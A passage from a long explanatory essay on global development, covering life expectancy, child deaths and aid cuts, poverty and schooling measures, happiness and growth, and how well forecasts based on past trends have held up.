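AIDS greatly reduced life expectancy in southern Africa. In Zimbabwe, it fell from about 60 years in the mid-1980s to about 45 in the early 2000s. In South Africa, it fell from about 63 years to 54, then rose to about 66 by 2019. Antiretroviral drugs were the main cause of the recovery. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues (2008) estimated that more than 330,000 South Africans died because their government, under President Thabo Mbeki, was slow to provide the drugs. The African region has since cut new HIV infections by 70 percent, according to WHO's *Global health gains face threat of reversal* (2026).

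Covid reduced life expectancy almost everywhere at once. The World Health Organization estimated in 2024 that global life expectancy fell by 1.8 years between 2019 and 2021. That erased a decade of gains, according to PAHO's *COVID-19 eliminated a decade of progress in global level of life expectancy*. The WHO estimates that the pandemic led to 22.1 million more deaths than expected between 2020 and 2023, while governments reported 7.0 million Covid deaths. In 2021, the worst year, deaths were 17.9 percent higher than expected, according to WHO (2026).

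Sources disagree on whether life expectancy has fully recovered from the pandemic. The WHO's figure for 2023 is still just below its 2019 figure, although women are back at their earlier level. UN figures show 72.6 years in 2019 and 73.3 in 2024, according to Longevity Alliance. KSL's *Global life expectancy back to pre-pandemic levels* reports that the Global Burden of Disease study also found a return to the pre-pandemic level by 2023. For 2019, the WHO's figure is 0.8 years higher than the UN's, so differences of a few months between sources mean little. Only a third of countries meet the WHO's standard for high-quality mortality data.

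Death rates are back to normal, but even a full recovery in period life expectancy would not undo the pandemic's deaths or make up for the several years of progress the world had expected by now. Healthy life expectancy, which counts only years in good health, was 62.8 years in 2023, still 0.4 years below 2019, according to Global Issues. Andrade and colleagues point out that the wars and pandemics of the early twentieth century also caused sharp dips in period life expectancy without slowing the gains from one cohort to the next. Short shocks have done less lasting damage than the slow declines in Russia and southern Africa.

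### Child deaths and the aid cuts

The UN estimates that 4.9 million children died before their fifth birthday in 2024 (UNICEF, *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality*, 2026). The death rate fell by 3.9 percent a year between 2000 and 2015, but has fallen by only 1.5 percent a year since. If the earlier pace had continued, about a million fewer children would have died in 2024.

Part of the slowdown comes from a change in what kills children. Since 2000, the death rate among children between one month and five years old has fallen by 75 percent for diarrhoea and 63 percent for pneumonia, while the death rate among newborns from premature birth has fallen by only 30 percent. Newborns now account for nearly half of all deaths under five, and saving them often takes skilled care at birth, which is harder to deliver than a vaccine. But malaria is still the biggest killer after the first month, and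 UNICEF's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026) attributes slower progress against it to conflict, drug resistance and invasive mosquitoes. Many of the remaining deaths could be prevented cheaply, so child death rates can still fall much further.

The Gates Foundation's *Three Key Insights from the 2025 Goalkeepers Report* (2025) projected that child deaths would rise in 2025 for the first time in a generation, to 4.8 million. That is lower than the UN's figure for 2024, but the foundation uses estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre, which put the 2024 total at 4.6 million, according to Devex's *Child deaths rise in historic reversal, Gates Foundation reveals* (2025). The projected rise of about 200,000 therefore appears only within that series. Successive rounds of UN estimates can't be compared with one another either. The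 previous round gave 4.8 million for 2023, which is lower than the latest round's figure for 2024, but UNICEF says that deaths are still falling and that new data and methods raised the estimates.

The projection depends on cuts to health aid. The Gates Foundation estimates that development assistance for health fell by 26.9 percent in 2025, and the model included the cuts known by 17 October of that year (*2025 Data Sources*, 2025). The projection forecasts the effect of reduced funding and was made before anyone could have counted the deaths. Parrou and Kraus report that the foundation's newer projections, made a year later, showed the decline barely continuing.

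Estimates of the wider toll are larger and less certain. Cavalcanti, Rasella and colleagues (2025) compared death rates in 133 countries that received different amounts of aid from USAID, the American aid agency, between 2001 and 2021, adjusting for income and other factors. In The Lancet, they estimated that ending this aid would cause 14 million additional deaths by 2030 (range 8.5 to 19.7 million), including about 4.5 million children under five, or some 750,000 children a year. The Gates Foundation's projection implies fewer than 300,000 additional child deaths in 2025, even after allowing for the decline that would otherwise have happened.

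The two figures measure different things, since the American cuts were only partial in 2025 and the Lancet study assumes that nobody replaces the money. The study could also credit aid with lives that governments saved, if donors send more aid to countries whose governments already run good health programmes. Charles Kenny and Justin Sandefur of the Center for Global Development combined the money spent on each programme with what is known about the cost of saving a life. They put the deaths from reduced American spending in 2025 at between 500,000 and a million, across all ages. In all these estimates the cuts kill large numbers of people, but the totals differ severalfold.

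Better evidence will be slow to arrive. Until 2025, the United States also paid for the Demographic and Health Surveys, which supplied much of the data on child deaths in poor countries. According to UNICEF, the 20 countries with the highest death rates had 44 percent of child deaths in 2024 but supplied only 11 percent of the data behind the UN's estimates since 1990.

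## Do other measures of living conditions tell the same story?

Literacy, schooling, access to electricity and nutrition have all improved greatly, but most of these improvements have slowed in the last ten to fifteen years. The World Bank's speed-of-progress study is the most systematic evidence of the slowdown. It is probably right that progress has slowed, but the size of the slowdown depends on how one averages countries and how much of it one attributes to Covid. The United Nations reported in October 2026 that the number of people in multidimensional poverty had risen for the first time, though much of that rise came from population growth and better data.

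### Reading, schooling, electricity and food

Few governments before the twentieth century asked people whether they could read, so historians often infer literacy from whether people signed marriage registers with their name or a mark. Their estimates for the early nineteenth century are rough. From 1950 the figures come mostly from censuses and surveys.

| Measure | Early value | Recent value |
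|---|---|---|
| Adults who can read and write | about 12% in 1820, 56% in 1950 | about 88% in 2024 |
| Average years of schooling among adults | 3.2 in 1950 | 8.8 in 2023 |
| People with electricity at home | 78% in 2000 | 92% in 2023 |
| Undernourished people in developing countries | about a third in 1970 | 13% in 2015 |

Adult literacy will probably keep rising for decades even if schools stop improving. About 93 percent of people aged 15 to 24 can read, compared with 88 percent of all adults, and the average rises as older people who never went to school die. This makes literacy easier to forecast than poverty, but because the rise reflects schooling from decades ago, it is a poor measure of how schools are doing now.

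Years in school are also a poor guide to what children learn. *The State of Global Learning Poverty* (2022), by UNICEF, the World Bank and other agencies, estimated that 70 percent of ten-year-olds in low- and middle-income countries could not understand a simple written text, up from 57 percent before the pandemic. *A New Framework for Measuring Progress* (Mahler, 2026) reports that 778 million children live in economies with no recent internationally comparable test, so nobody can track this closely.

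Hunger is the clearest case of a recent reversal. The UN's food agency, the FAO, estimates undernourishment from a country's food supply, how unequally people share it and how many calories they need. By its figures, between 7 and 8 percent of the world's people were undernourished in 2019, 8.7 percent in 2022 and 8.2 percent in 2024. A separate measure, acute food insecurity, counts people whom a crisis has left dangerously short of food. In 2025 there were 266 million of them in 47 countries, according to Peoples Gazette (2026), and two-thirds lived in just ten countries. That figure can't be added to the FAO's because many people are in both groups.

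### How the World Bank measures the speed of progress

It is hard to say whether progress has slowed when the measures use different units and start from different levels. India's campaign against open defecation reduced the share of people who practised it from 33 to 20 percent in five years. Mahler points out that this can be described as a fall of 13 percentage points or of 40 percent, and the choice affects how India compares with other countries. A country that went from 5 to 1 percent would look much worse than India in percentage points but much better in percent.

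The speed score avoids the choice by converting every change into time. The researchers use data on all countries since 1950 to estimate how fast countries at each level typically improved. Joining these estimates gives a typical path from the worst levels to the best. They then take a country's change over five years and work out how long it would have taken on that path:

speed = years the change typically takes / years the country took

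If countries with a poverty rate near 40 percent typically cut it by one point a year, and countries near 20 percent by half a point, then going from 40 to 35 percent typically takes five years and going from 20 to 15 percent takes ten. A country that goes from 40 to 35 percent in five years scores 1, and a country that goes from 20 to 15 percent in five years scores 2, because it made ten years of typical progress in half the time. A country where poverty rose from 15 to 20 percent in five years scores −2, because it lost ten years of typical progress.

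The six long-run indicators are poverty, life expectancy, schooling, electricity supply, women's political empowerment, and the carbon intensity of the economy, which is emissions per unit of output. Mahler and colleagues find that life expectancy and electricity supply are improving at their slowest pace since 1950, schooling is improving at its slowest since the 1960s, and poverty is falling at its slowest since the 1990s. Women's political empowerment is declining for the first time.

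Mahler and Wadhwa estimate that women's political empowerment would be 15 percent higher if progress had not slowed in the last decade. They also examined 20 indicators with shorter records. Progress is at its slowest on record for child deaths, stunted growth, undernourishment, vaccination, cereal yields and national income per person, among others. It is accelerating only for university enrolment, mobile phone subscriptions and internet use.

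Development takes a very long time, even at typical speed. Mahler estimates that a country moving as fast as Singapore or South Korea would still need about 75 years to get from the worst levels observed to some of the best. According to Mahler and colleagues, 54 countries are more than a century away from the standards of developed countries at their current pace.

Mahler describes several limits of the method. It can't score forest cover, because countries have not typically gained forest over time, so there is no path of progress to compare them with. It works badly for deaths from natural disasters, which a single earthquake can sharply increase. The typical path is also uncertain at high levels of development, which few countries have reached, and new technology or climate change could make past paths a poor guide to future ones.

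### How well does the finding hold up?

Each country counts equally in the average, whatever its population. If one country of a billion people develops at speed 3 and nine countries of 10 million people each develop at speed 0.5, the average country's speed is 0.75, but the average weighted by population is about 2.8. The finding therefore describes the typical country, and India's large fall in poverty since 2011 counts no more than an equal rise in poverty in a country with a hundredth of its population. Weighting by population would raise the score for the last decade, but also the scores for 1990 to 2010, when China was cutting poverty fast, so it could make the slowdown look larger or smaller.

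Covid accounts for part of the slowdown. World life expectancy rose by 0.7 years between 2019 and 2024, compared with about 1.5 years in a typical five-year span between 1990 and 2019. Any five-year score that starts before the pandemic and ends during or soon after it will look bad. Scores that start in 2021 will make the recovery look like unusually fast progress.

Mahler and colleagues conclude, however, that the slowdown began around 2010 and that Covid made it worse but was not its only cause. Other evidence supports this timing. Gains in life expectancy in several rich countries shrank from about 2012, and the fall in child deaths slowed after 2015.

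The Social Progress Index, built from 57 social and environmental indicators in 171 countries, suggests that progress stalled later. Its scores rose slowly until 2021 and have stagnated since, according to Social Progress Imperative's *New Report Reveals Stagnation in Global Social Progress* (2026). The index begins in 2011, so it can't show whether progress was faster before then. It includes political rights and press freedom, which have declined since 2011 and pull the total down. Social Progress Imperative blames populist and authoritarian leaders, but it lists Canada among the ten least improved countries, which fits that explanation poorly.

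A ceiling could also produce a slowdown. When 99 percent of homes have electricity, the share can't rise by another five points. The speed score allows for this, but the average could still fall when countries reach the ceiling. Suppose five countries develop at speed 1.5 and five at speed 0.5, for an average of 1. If the fast five reach the ceiling and drop out of the average, it falls to 0.5, although no country has slowed down. This effect may well explain some of the slowdown in poverty reduction, because many of the fastest countries have already reached the ceiling. It explains much less of the slowdown in schooling and life expectancy, where no country has reached one.

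The data raise further doubts about the slowdown. *Reproducibility package for The World Is Developing At Its Slowest Pace* (Mahler, Serajuddin and colleagues, 2026) lists two sources for schooling, one of which ends in 2010, about when the slowdown begins, and joining two series can create a false break. The electricity data come from the UN's energy statistics, which record how much electricity countries produce and use, so a rich country that switches to efficient lights and appliances could appear to fall behind. Life expectancy comes from a single UN source and also shows the slowdown, so these problems probably affect the size of the slowdown more than whether it exists.

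### The rise in multidimensional poverty

A household can be above the $3.00 line and still have no clean water or nearby school. The global Multidimensional Poverty Index, which the United Nations Development Programme publishes with a research centre at Oxford, measures such deprivations directly, using ten indicators with different weights.

| Dimension | Indicators | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
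| Health | Nutrition, child deaths | 1/6 |
| Education | Years of schooling, school attendance | 1/6 |
| Living standards | Cooking fuel, sanitation, drinking water, electricity, housing, assets | 1/18 |

A household is poor if the weights of its deprivations add up to at least a third. An undernourished member and a child out of school are enough, as are all six deprivations in living standards, but five of those six alone are not. The index is the share of people who are poor multiplied by the average share of weighted deprivations they face. In Nigeria, 38.7 percent of people are poor and they face about 54 percent of the weighted deprivations on average, so the index is 0.208.

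UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) classifies 1.2 billion of the 6.3 billion people in 108 countries, or 18.9 percent, as poor. On a like-for-like basis, that is 51.5 million more than in the previous update and the first increase since the index began in 2010, according to UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026).

New population estimates for 95 countries without new surveys account for 15.8 million of the increase. For these countries, the statisticians multiply an old poverty rate by a newer population. Some of the surveys date back to 2014, according to Our World in Data. If poverty has fallen in those countries since their last survey, some of these 15.8 million people are not poor.

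The other 35.7 million come from the 13 countries with new surveys, of which Nigeria matters most. On comparable data, the number of poor Nigerians rose from 72.2 million in 2021 to 90.1 million in 2024, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). Abu-bashal's *BM* (2026), a Turkish news report, attributes three-quarters of that increase to a higher poverty rate and the rest to population growth. The higher rate therefore accounts for about 13 million people, whose lives clearly got worse.

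But the latest survey, without the adjustments that make it comparable with earlier ones, gives a Nigerian total of 113.3 million, 23 million higher. The totals differ because comparisons over time use only the indicators included in every survey round. When an indicator is missing, the others in its dimension get more weight, as Our World in Data explains. A household with an undernourished member and a child out of school counts as poor if the survey measured nutrition. If it did not, the household's score is only a sixth, which is too low to count as poor. Adding an indicator to a survey can therefore raise the number of people counted as poor by millions, even if their lives have not changed.

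If the whole gap entered the global count, Nigeria alone would account for more than the full 35.7 million, and the other 12 countries together would have slightly reduced the total. In that case, only about a quarter of the reported global rise reflects well-documented worsening. Egypt, Nepal and Tajikistan reduced both the poverty rate and the number of poor people, while in Angola and Zambia the rate fell but population growth raised the number.

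Some countries have improved quickly by this measure. Of the 89 countries with data over time, 33 have halved their index in less than 15 years. In Eswatini, a small country in southern Africa, the share of people in multidimensional poverty fell from 38.7 to 8.0 percent over 15 years, according to UNDP.

The index and the $3.00 line often classify different people as poor. *Beyond a single metric* (Alkire, Nogales and Ouagague, 2026) reports 1.2 billion multidimensionally poor people and 971 million below $3.00 a day in the same 108 countries. The $3.00 figure is higher than the World Bank's own global estimate, probably because the paper uses older data for some countries to match the two measures. The two poverty rates are within 10 percentage points of each other in only 12 of 40 countries in sub-Saharan Africa. South Asia has 393 million multidimensionally poor people, twice as many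 as live below the $3.00 line there. The fast fall in the region's income poverty therefore overstates the improvement in people's health, schooling and housing.

### Does growth make people happier?

Surveys also ask people how satisfied they are with their lives. The economist Richard Easterlin's *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?* (1974) described what economists now call the Easterlin paradox. Within a country, richer people report being happier than poorer ones, but Americans as a whole had not become clearly happier since the 1940s, although incomes had risen a great deal. One explanation is that people judge their income against other people's, so a general rise leaves everyone feeling much the same.

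Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed this in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008). They found that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income by about the same amount whether one compares people within a country or compares rich and poor countries:

satisfaction = a + b × ln(income), with b about 0.35 standard deviations

If that is right, doubling everyone's income raises average satisfaction by about 0.24 standard deviations, a noticeable gain, but doubling income takes 35 years at 2 percent growth. They also found that satisfaction tended to rise as countries grew. Japan had been a leading example of the paradox, but its survey questions changed several times, and satisfaction rose during periods when the wording stayed the same. They accepted that the United States was an exception.

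Easterlin and colleagues replied in 2010 with data from 37 countries. They argued that happiness and income moved together over a few years because both fall in recessions and rise in recoveries, but they found no relationship over ten years or more. In China, average incomes grew enormously between 1990 and 2010, but satisfaction showed no overall gain. It fell in the 1990s, when state firms laid off millions of workers, and recovered later.

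The data may not be good enough to settle whether economic growth raises life satisfaction. Under Stevenson and Wolfers's formula, a country that grows at 3 percent for ten years should gain only 0.07 standard deviations more satisfaction than one that grows at 1 percent. A change in the order of survey questions could hide a difference that small. People in poor countries report much lower satisfaction than people in rich ones, which is hard to explain if income hardly matters. But decades of growth don't guarantee a happier population, as the American record shows.

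### Environmental damage and farmed animals

Of the six long-run indicators in the speed study, only carbon intensity concerns the environment, and it can improve while environmental damage grows. If emissions per dollar of output fall by 2 percent a year and the economy grows by 3 percent, total emissions still rise by about 1 percent a year, and the climate responds to the total. Deforestation is rising again after declining earlier in the decade, according to Circular Online's *No sector on track to meet global climate goals, report finds*.

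None of the measures above covers animals, although rising incomes affect them greatly. People slaughtered about 7 billion chickens in 1961 and more than 75 billion in 2023, by the FAO's figures, and farmers raise most of them in crowded industrial sheds. Estimates for farmed fish are rougher, ranging from 78 to 171 billion killed in 2019. Better diets count as progress in the nutrition figures, and more meat and eggs are a real improvement for many poor families. Anyone who thinks a chicken's suffering matters even slightly has to set these numbers against the human gains, and the answer depends on how much weight they give to animals, which statistics can't determine.

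In May 2026 a group of experts appointed by the UN Secretary-General proposed a dashboard of indicators for governments to use alongside GDP, covering well-being, equality and sustainability. The economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig led the group, and the UN General Assembly will now discuss its recommendations, according to Scoop's *United Nations Proposes New Global Dashboard To Measure Progress Beyond GDP*. A dashboard displays each indicator separately, which avoids the arbitrary weights of a single index, but governments must still decide what to do when incomes rise but the environment gets worse. The dashboard draws on the indicators that the UN already uses for its development goals, so it will have the same gaps in countries that rarely run surveys.

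## How well have forecasts based on past progress turned out?

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper distinguished laws from trends. A law describes what always happens under given conditions. A trend is a pattern that held in certain places for a certain time, and it lasts only as long as the conditions that produced it. Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, quotes his example of a broken thread. Explaining the break requires both the law that such a thread can carry only one pound and the fact that somebody hung two pounds on it. Someone who knew only that threads had been breaking all year couldn't predict whether the next one would break.

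Popper criticised thinkers who looked for laws of history for treating a trend as a law and never asking what would happen if its conditions changed. One of them was John Stuart Mill, who believed that society generally tended to improve and would go on doing so, apart from temporary exceptions. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, adds that even someone who knows several of the conditions behind a trend can't be sure of having found them all, and so can't say how long it will last.

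In a preface quoted in naimisha_forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper accepts that economists can predict what will happen under certain conditions. A useful poverty forecast therefore includes its conditions, such as growth in the countries where poor people live, so that others can check whether they were met.

### The poverty forecasts of 2013

In April 2013 the World Bank set a goal of cutting extreme poverty to 3 percent of the world's people by 2030. Poverty in developing countries had halved in twenty years, and the singer Bono said that the "zero zone" was "just around the corner".

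The simplest forecast is a straight line. In figures that the Bank published in 2016, 35 percent of people were extremely poor in 1990 and 10.7 percent in 2013, a fall of about 1.06 percentage points a year. The line through those points is

rate = 35 − 1.06 × (year − 1990)

It reaches zero in 2023 and −3 percent in 2026. The Bank's estimate for 2026 is about 10 percent.

The comparison is slightly unfair because the Bank's poverty line was $1.90 a day then and is $3.00 now, but using $3.00 throughout gives much the same result. The rate at that line was about 43 percent in 1990 and, by the United Nations' figures, about 13 percent in 2015. A straight line through those points reaches zero around the start of 2026, which is too low by the full 10 percentage points.

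Since a poverty rate can't fall below zero, a more careful forecaster would assume that it falls by the same proportion each year. A fall from 43 to 13 percent in 25 years works out to 4.7 percent a year, which gives a forecast of 7.7 percent for 2026. That is wrong by only about two points, or some 180 million people.

Martin Ravallion's *How Long Will It Take to Lift One Billion People Out of Poverty?* (2013) estimated that a billion people would escape extreme poverty by about 2025–30 if developing countries kept up their recent pace. If countries other than China went back to their slower pace of the 1980s and 1990s, it would take fifty years or more. The World Bank then counted about 1.2 billion people below its line of $1.25 a day in 2005 prices. At roughly the same standard of living, it counted 692 million in 2024, or about 540 million after the 2025 revision of the data. The number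 had therefore fallen by between half and two-thirds of a billion just before the 2025–30 period in the optimistic estimate.

Chandy, Ledlie and Penciakova (2013), in *The Final Countdown*, forecast poverty country by country. Their central forecast used consumption growth projections from the Economist Intelligence Unit, a forecasting company, and assumed that inequality in each country would stay the same. In that forecast, the share of people in developing countries living below $1.25 a day fell from 22.4 percent in 2008 to 9.9 percent in 2020 and 5.4 percent in 2030. They called predicting poverty "a fool's errand" and gave a range for 2030, from 1.4 percent with fast growth and falling inequality to 15.2 percent with slow growth and rising inequality.

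They also expected the decline to slow around 2020, even if consumption grew slightly faster than before. The reason is that growth lifts out of poverty only the people who are just below the line:

people crossing the line each year ≈ people per dollar of consumption near the line × the line × growth rate

In 2010 about 85 million people lived on between $1.20 and $1.25 a day, a density of 1.7 billion people per dollar. With growth of 3.1 percent a year, about 66 million people would rise above the $1.25 line each year (1.7 billion × 1.25 × 0.031). The table applies the same formula to the other figures.

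| Period | People living on $1.20 to $1.25 a day | Growth in consumption per person | People crossing the line each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | just over 100 million | 2.3% | about 60 million |
| 2010 | 85 million | 3.1% | about 66 million |
| 2020 (forecast) | 56 million | 3.4% | about 48 million |
| 2030 (forecast) | 28 million | 3.4% | about 24 million |

The fall in poverty looked steady before 2010 because faster growth made up for the shrinking number of people just below the poverty line. By 2020 too few people were left there for any plausible growth rate to compensate. Chandy and colleagues compared the global fall in poverty to a relay race, with China running first, India second and Sub-Saharan Africa last. They expected Africa to cut the rate by at most 0.3 percentage points in any year, because its poor lived so far below the line.

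For 2024, their central forecast implies about 530 million poor people, close to the 540 million in the Bank's revised data but about 160 million below the Bank's earlier estimate of 692 million. Its success on the revised data was partly luck. They expected poverty in Sub-Saharan Africa to fall to 23.6 percent by 2030, but the Bank's estimate for 2022, before the revision, was about 37 percent. If the total was right, faster progress elsewhere, probably in India, must have made up for slower progress in Africa.

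The World Bank will almost certainly miss its goal of reducing extreme poverty to 3 percent of the world's population by 2030. In 2024, when it still set the extreme poverty line at $2.15 a day, it projected a 2030 rate of 7.3 percent.

Max Roser also warned the United Nations in 2018 that progress would slow. The title of his May 2019 essay said that half a billion people were expected to be extremely poor in 2030. He already blamed the slowdown on stagnation in the poorest economies. In his 2025 update for Our World in Data, he writes that he is "always skeptical" of claims that the future will look very different from the past, but thinks this one is true.

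Roser's newer projection of 793 million people in extreme poverty in 2030 uses a poverty line of $3.00 a day, while his 2019 essay used $1.90. Without the roughly 277 million people that the higher line adds, the projection would be 516 million, close to his original figure. Roser was right about the main reason for the slowdown, though he couldn't have known about the pandemic, and new surveys have since changed the data.

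### How long countries keep up their growth

Roser's warning also relies on extrapolation, because it assumes that stagnant economies will stay stagnant. In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, Pritchett and Summers used data on up to 142 countries since 1950 to test how well a country's growth in one decade predicts its growth in the next. The correlation was between 0.34 and 0.36 for most pairs of decades, and 0.24 for the most recent pair, the 1990s and 2000s. A correlation of 1 would mean that past growth predicted future growth perfectly, and 0 that it was no help. Growth in the 1990s explained less than 6 percent of the differences between countries' growth in the 2000s, and growth in the 1970s was no help in predicting it.

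This is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusual results to be followed by more ordinary ones. A simple version of their forecast is

expected growth = world average + b × (past growth − world average)

Pritchett and Summers estimate that about 30 percent of the gap between a country's past growth rate and the world average persists over the next decade. Simply extending past growth assumes that the whole gap persists, and ignoring the past assumes that none of it does. If the world average is 2 percent, their estimate implies a forecast of 4.4 percent for a country that has been growing at 10 percent, and 1.1 percent for one that has been shrinking by 1 percent.

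Several forecasts have gone wrong because people assumed that recent growth rates would continue. In 1961 Paul Samuelson's economics textbook gave the Soviet Union a substantial chance of overtaking the American economy by the 1980s. Brazil grew by 5.2 percent a year per person from 1967 to 1980 and then not at all for 22 years, which nobody had predicted. Pessimists can make the same mistake. Around 2003 many people had given up on African growth, and within a decade most of the world's fastest-growing economies were African.

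For China and India, Pritchett and Summers used a version of their formula that also allowed for each country's income level. The last row of the table gives approximate growth according to official statistics.

| Growth in GDP per person, per year | China | India |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | 9.7% | 6.0% |
| 2013–23, as Pritchett and Summers forecast | 5.0% | 4.2% |
| 2013–23, official figures | between 5 and 6% | just under 5% |

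Pritchett and Summers's forecasts were slightly too low, but much closer than forecasts that growth would continue at its earlier pace. The pandemic brought growth closer to their forecasts by lowering the average for the decade. In October 2013 the International Monetary Fund forecast growth of 6.5 percent a year for China and 5.1 percent for India between 2014 and 2018, which was nearly exact for China and too low for India. The IMF's forecasters did well over those five years partly because they already expected China to slow. Pritchett and Summers also thought that China's authoritarian government and state control of business made a sudden collapse in growth more likely. According to official figures, Chinese growth has slowed gradually instead.

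The results are encouraging for the poorest countries. Above-average growth was fairly persistent, with a b of 0.44, but below-average growth had a b of only 0.07, so on average a bad decade was almost no help in predicting the next one. This is a reason to doubt projections in which today's stagnant economies stay stagnant until 2050. It is a weaker reason for countries such as Madagascar, which have had many bad decades in a row, because the average over 142 countries includes many that were recovering from a single debt crisis or recession.

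### The wager over metal prices

Supporters of extrapolation often cite a bet between Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich, whose 1968 book *The Population Bomb* predicted that population growth would exhaust resources and cause mass famine. Ehrlich once said he would take even money that England would not exist in the year 2000. Simon expected raw materials not to become more expensive in the long run.

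In 1980 Ehrlich picked five metals, chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and the two men staked $200 on each. If the metals' total price, adjusted for inflation, rose over ten years, Simon would pay Ehrlich the difference, and if it fell, Ehrlich would pay Simon. All five metals became cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. The terms were riskier for Simon, because Ehrlich could lose at most $1,000 while Simon's possible loss had no limit.

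Simon was right that the metals would get cheaper, but the timing favored him. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, applied the same bet to every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008, 99 in all. Ehrlich would have won 61.6 percent of them, with an average gain of 12.8 percent. The 1980s were one of Ehrlich's 15 worst decades. The 99 periods overlap heavily, so they contain only about ten separate decades' worth of evidence, and a single commodity boom can determine the winner in many of them.

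*Luck or Insight*, a reply published by HumanProgress and written by economists sympathetic to Simon, measures each metal's price by how long an American blue-collar worker must work to buy it. By that measure, Simon wins 54.2 percent of 110 periods up to 2019. He wins 69.9 percent excluding periods affected by American wars, which the economists left out because the original contract would have cancelled the bet if the United States was at war when it ended. Between 1900 and 2019, the metals' dollar price rose about 30-fold and blue-collar pay rose about 236-fold, so the working time needed to buy them fell by 87 percent.

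The working time needed to buy a metal is a useful measure of what workers can afford, but using it changes the bet, because Ehrlich had bet on scarcity. If a metal's price only keeps up with inflation while wages grow 2 percent a year faster than inflation, the working time needed to buy it halves every 35 years. Simon would then win nearly every long bet because wages had grown, whether or not the metal had become scarcer.

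Long-run metal prices support Simon better than the wager does. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) finds that each man would have won about half the decades since 1900, and that after inflation the metals cost about as much now as in 1900. Meanwhile, annual world output grew 40-fold for copper and 250-fold for nickel. If Ehrlich had been right about scarcity, prices should have risen a great deal. But prices haven't fallen steadily either, and whether they have risen or fallen depends on the starting year. Kirchner's *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* finds that copper cost more in 2024 than in 1980 but less than in 1900.

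### The American growth line

The best case for extrapolation is the growth of income per person in the United States. According to *The Facts of Economic Growth*, it rose nearly 17-fold, from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, an average of about 2 percent a year. *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones 2023) plots 150 years of these incomes on a scale where constant percentage growth makes a straight line. The points stay very close to the line, although growth was faster in some decades than in others.

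In a 1995 paper, Jones imagined an economist in 1929 who extended the 1880–1929 trend in American incomes to 1987. The forecast would have been off by only about 5 percent, despite a world war and the Great Depression, when incomes fell by more than a quarter.

Pritchett and Summers describe a similar success in Denmark. Extrapolating its growth rate between 1890 and 1916, 1.9 percent a year, predicts its GDP per person in 2010 to within 1 percent. They think this worked because Denmark was already growing at close to the world's long-run average of about 2 percent, so extrapolation and regression to the mean gave the same answer. Extrapolation would have failed for Brazil in 1980 or Japan in 1990.

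The choice of country also affects how reliable growth looks. Economists study the United States because it is the richest large economy today, and a country can't hold that position after a century of poor growth. In 1900 an economist might reasonably have picked Argentina, which was then one of the richer countries and has since had repeated booms and collapses. The American record is strong evidence that growth at the technological frontier can be steady for a very long time, but nobody could have been sure in 1870 which country would grow that steadily.

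Total factor productivity (TFP) is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. In *Additive Growth* (2022), Thomas Philippon, an economist at New York University, argues that TFP grows by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. *Is Growth Additive?* (Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) develops the argument.

"Additive Growth" fits two patterns, a constant yearly gain and a constant percentage growth rate, to American productivity from 1947 to 1983 and uses each to forecast the years to 2019. If productivity was 1 in 1947 and rose by 0.025 a year, it was 1.9 in 1983 and 2.8 in 2019. If it instead grew by a constant percentage and also reached 1.9 in 1983, it would reach 3.6 in 2019. Actual productivity stayed close to the lower forecast. Economists have long puzzled over why American productivity growth slowed, but if the yearly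 gain is constant, the percentage has to fall. A gain of 0.025 is 2.5 percent of 1 but only 1.25 percent of 2.

The paper then tested 23 countries, and the constant-amount model did better in most of them. The constant-percentage model's errors over ten years were 30 to 60 percent larger. The paper also found no lasting acceleration in Asian economies such as Taiwan, even during their "miracle" years.

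The difference between growth by a fixed amount and growth by a fixed percentage is small at first and becomes very large. An income of 100 that grows by 2 a year reaches 170 after 35 years and 300 after a century, while one that grows by 2 percent a year reaches 200 and 724.

Philippon's case is strong for the period since the Second World War but weaker for longer periods, because he finds that the yearly gain itself changed in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. The last change more than tripled the gain in the United States, and neither model could have predicted it. An economist in 1929 who expected constant gains would have been much too pessimistic about the 1950s, while Jones's imaginary economist, who expected constant percentage growth, was nearly right about 1987. The two tests use different measures, since income per person also depends on capital, schooling and the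 share of people in work. Even so, they show that a model can forecast better than its rival over seventy years and worse over a hundred.

### Which trends lasted

The longest-lasting trends had no natural floor or ceiling nearby and could draw on new sources of progress as old ones ran out. The clearest example is American growth, which Charles Jones suggests stayed near 2 percent because a major new technology, such as electricity or semiconductors, arrived every few decades. Record life expectancy among women also kept rising for a long time, as new countries took the lead. Metal prices stayed roughly flat because new mines and better methods kept up with demand.

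Extreme poverty kept falling because India's progress followed China's, but no large African economy has yet grown fast enough to follow India. Chandy and colleagues had foreseen this by 2013 from data on individual countries, including how far their poor were below the poverty line. They could not have predicted it from the global poverty rate alone, because that rate had fallen so steadily.

Forecasts that extend a single country's rapid growth have been the least reliable. In half a century of data, such growth has usually faded within a decade or two, and sometimes stopped abruptly. China's boom was unusual in lasting more than three decades, but growth there was also slower after 2013.

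Forecasters did best when they identified the conditions a trend depended on and checked them, but they can do this only for dangers they know to look for. Every successful extrapolation in this section held through wars, depressions and a pandemic, but no unprecedented catastrophe occurred during the periods they covered.

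## Can economic growth itself be expected to continue?

The steady 2 percent annual growth of American income per person is the trend most likely to last. Most economists who study long-run growth credit it to new ideas, and there is good evidence that each further percentage point of growth takes more research than the one before. Growth has stayed steady because the number of researchers rose much faster than the population, and that can't go on forever. Environmental damage could also slow growth, while artificial intelligence could make up for a shortage of researchers.

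### How ideas produce growth

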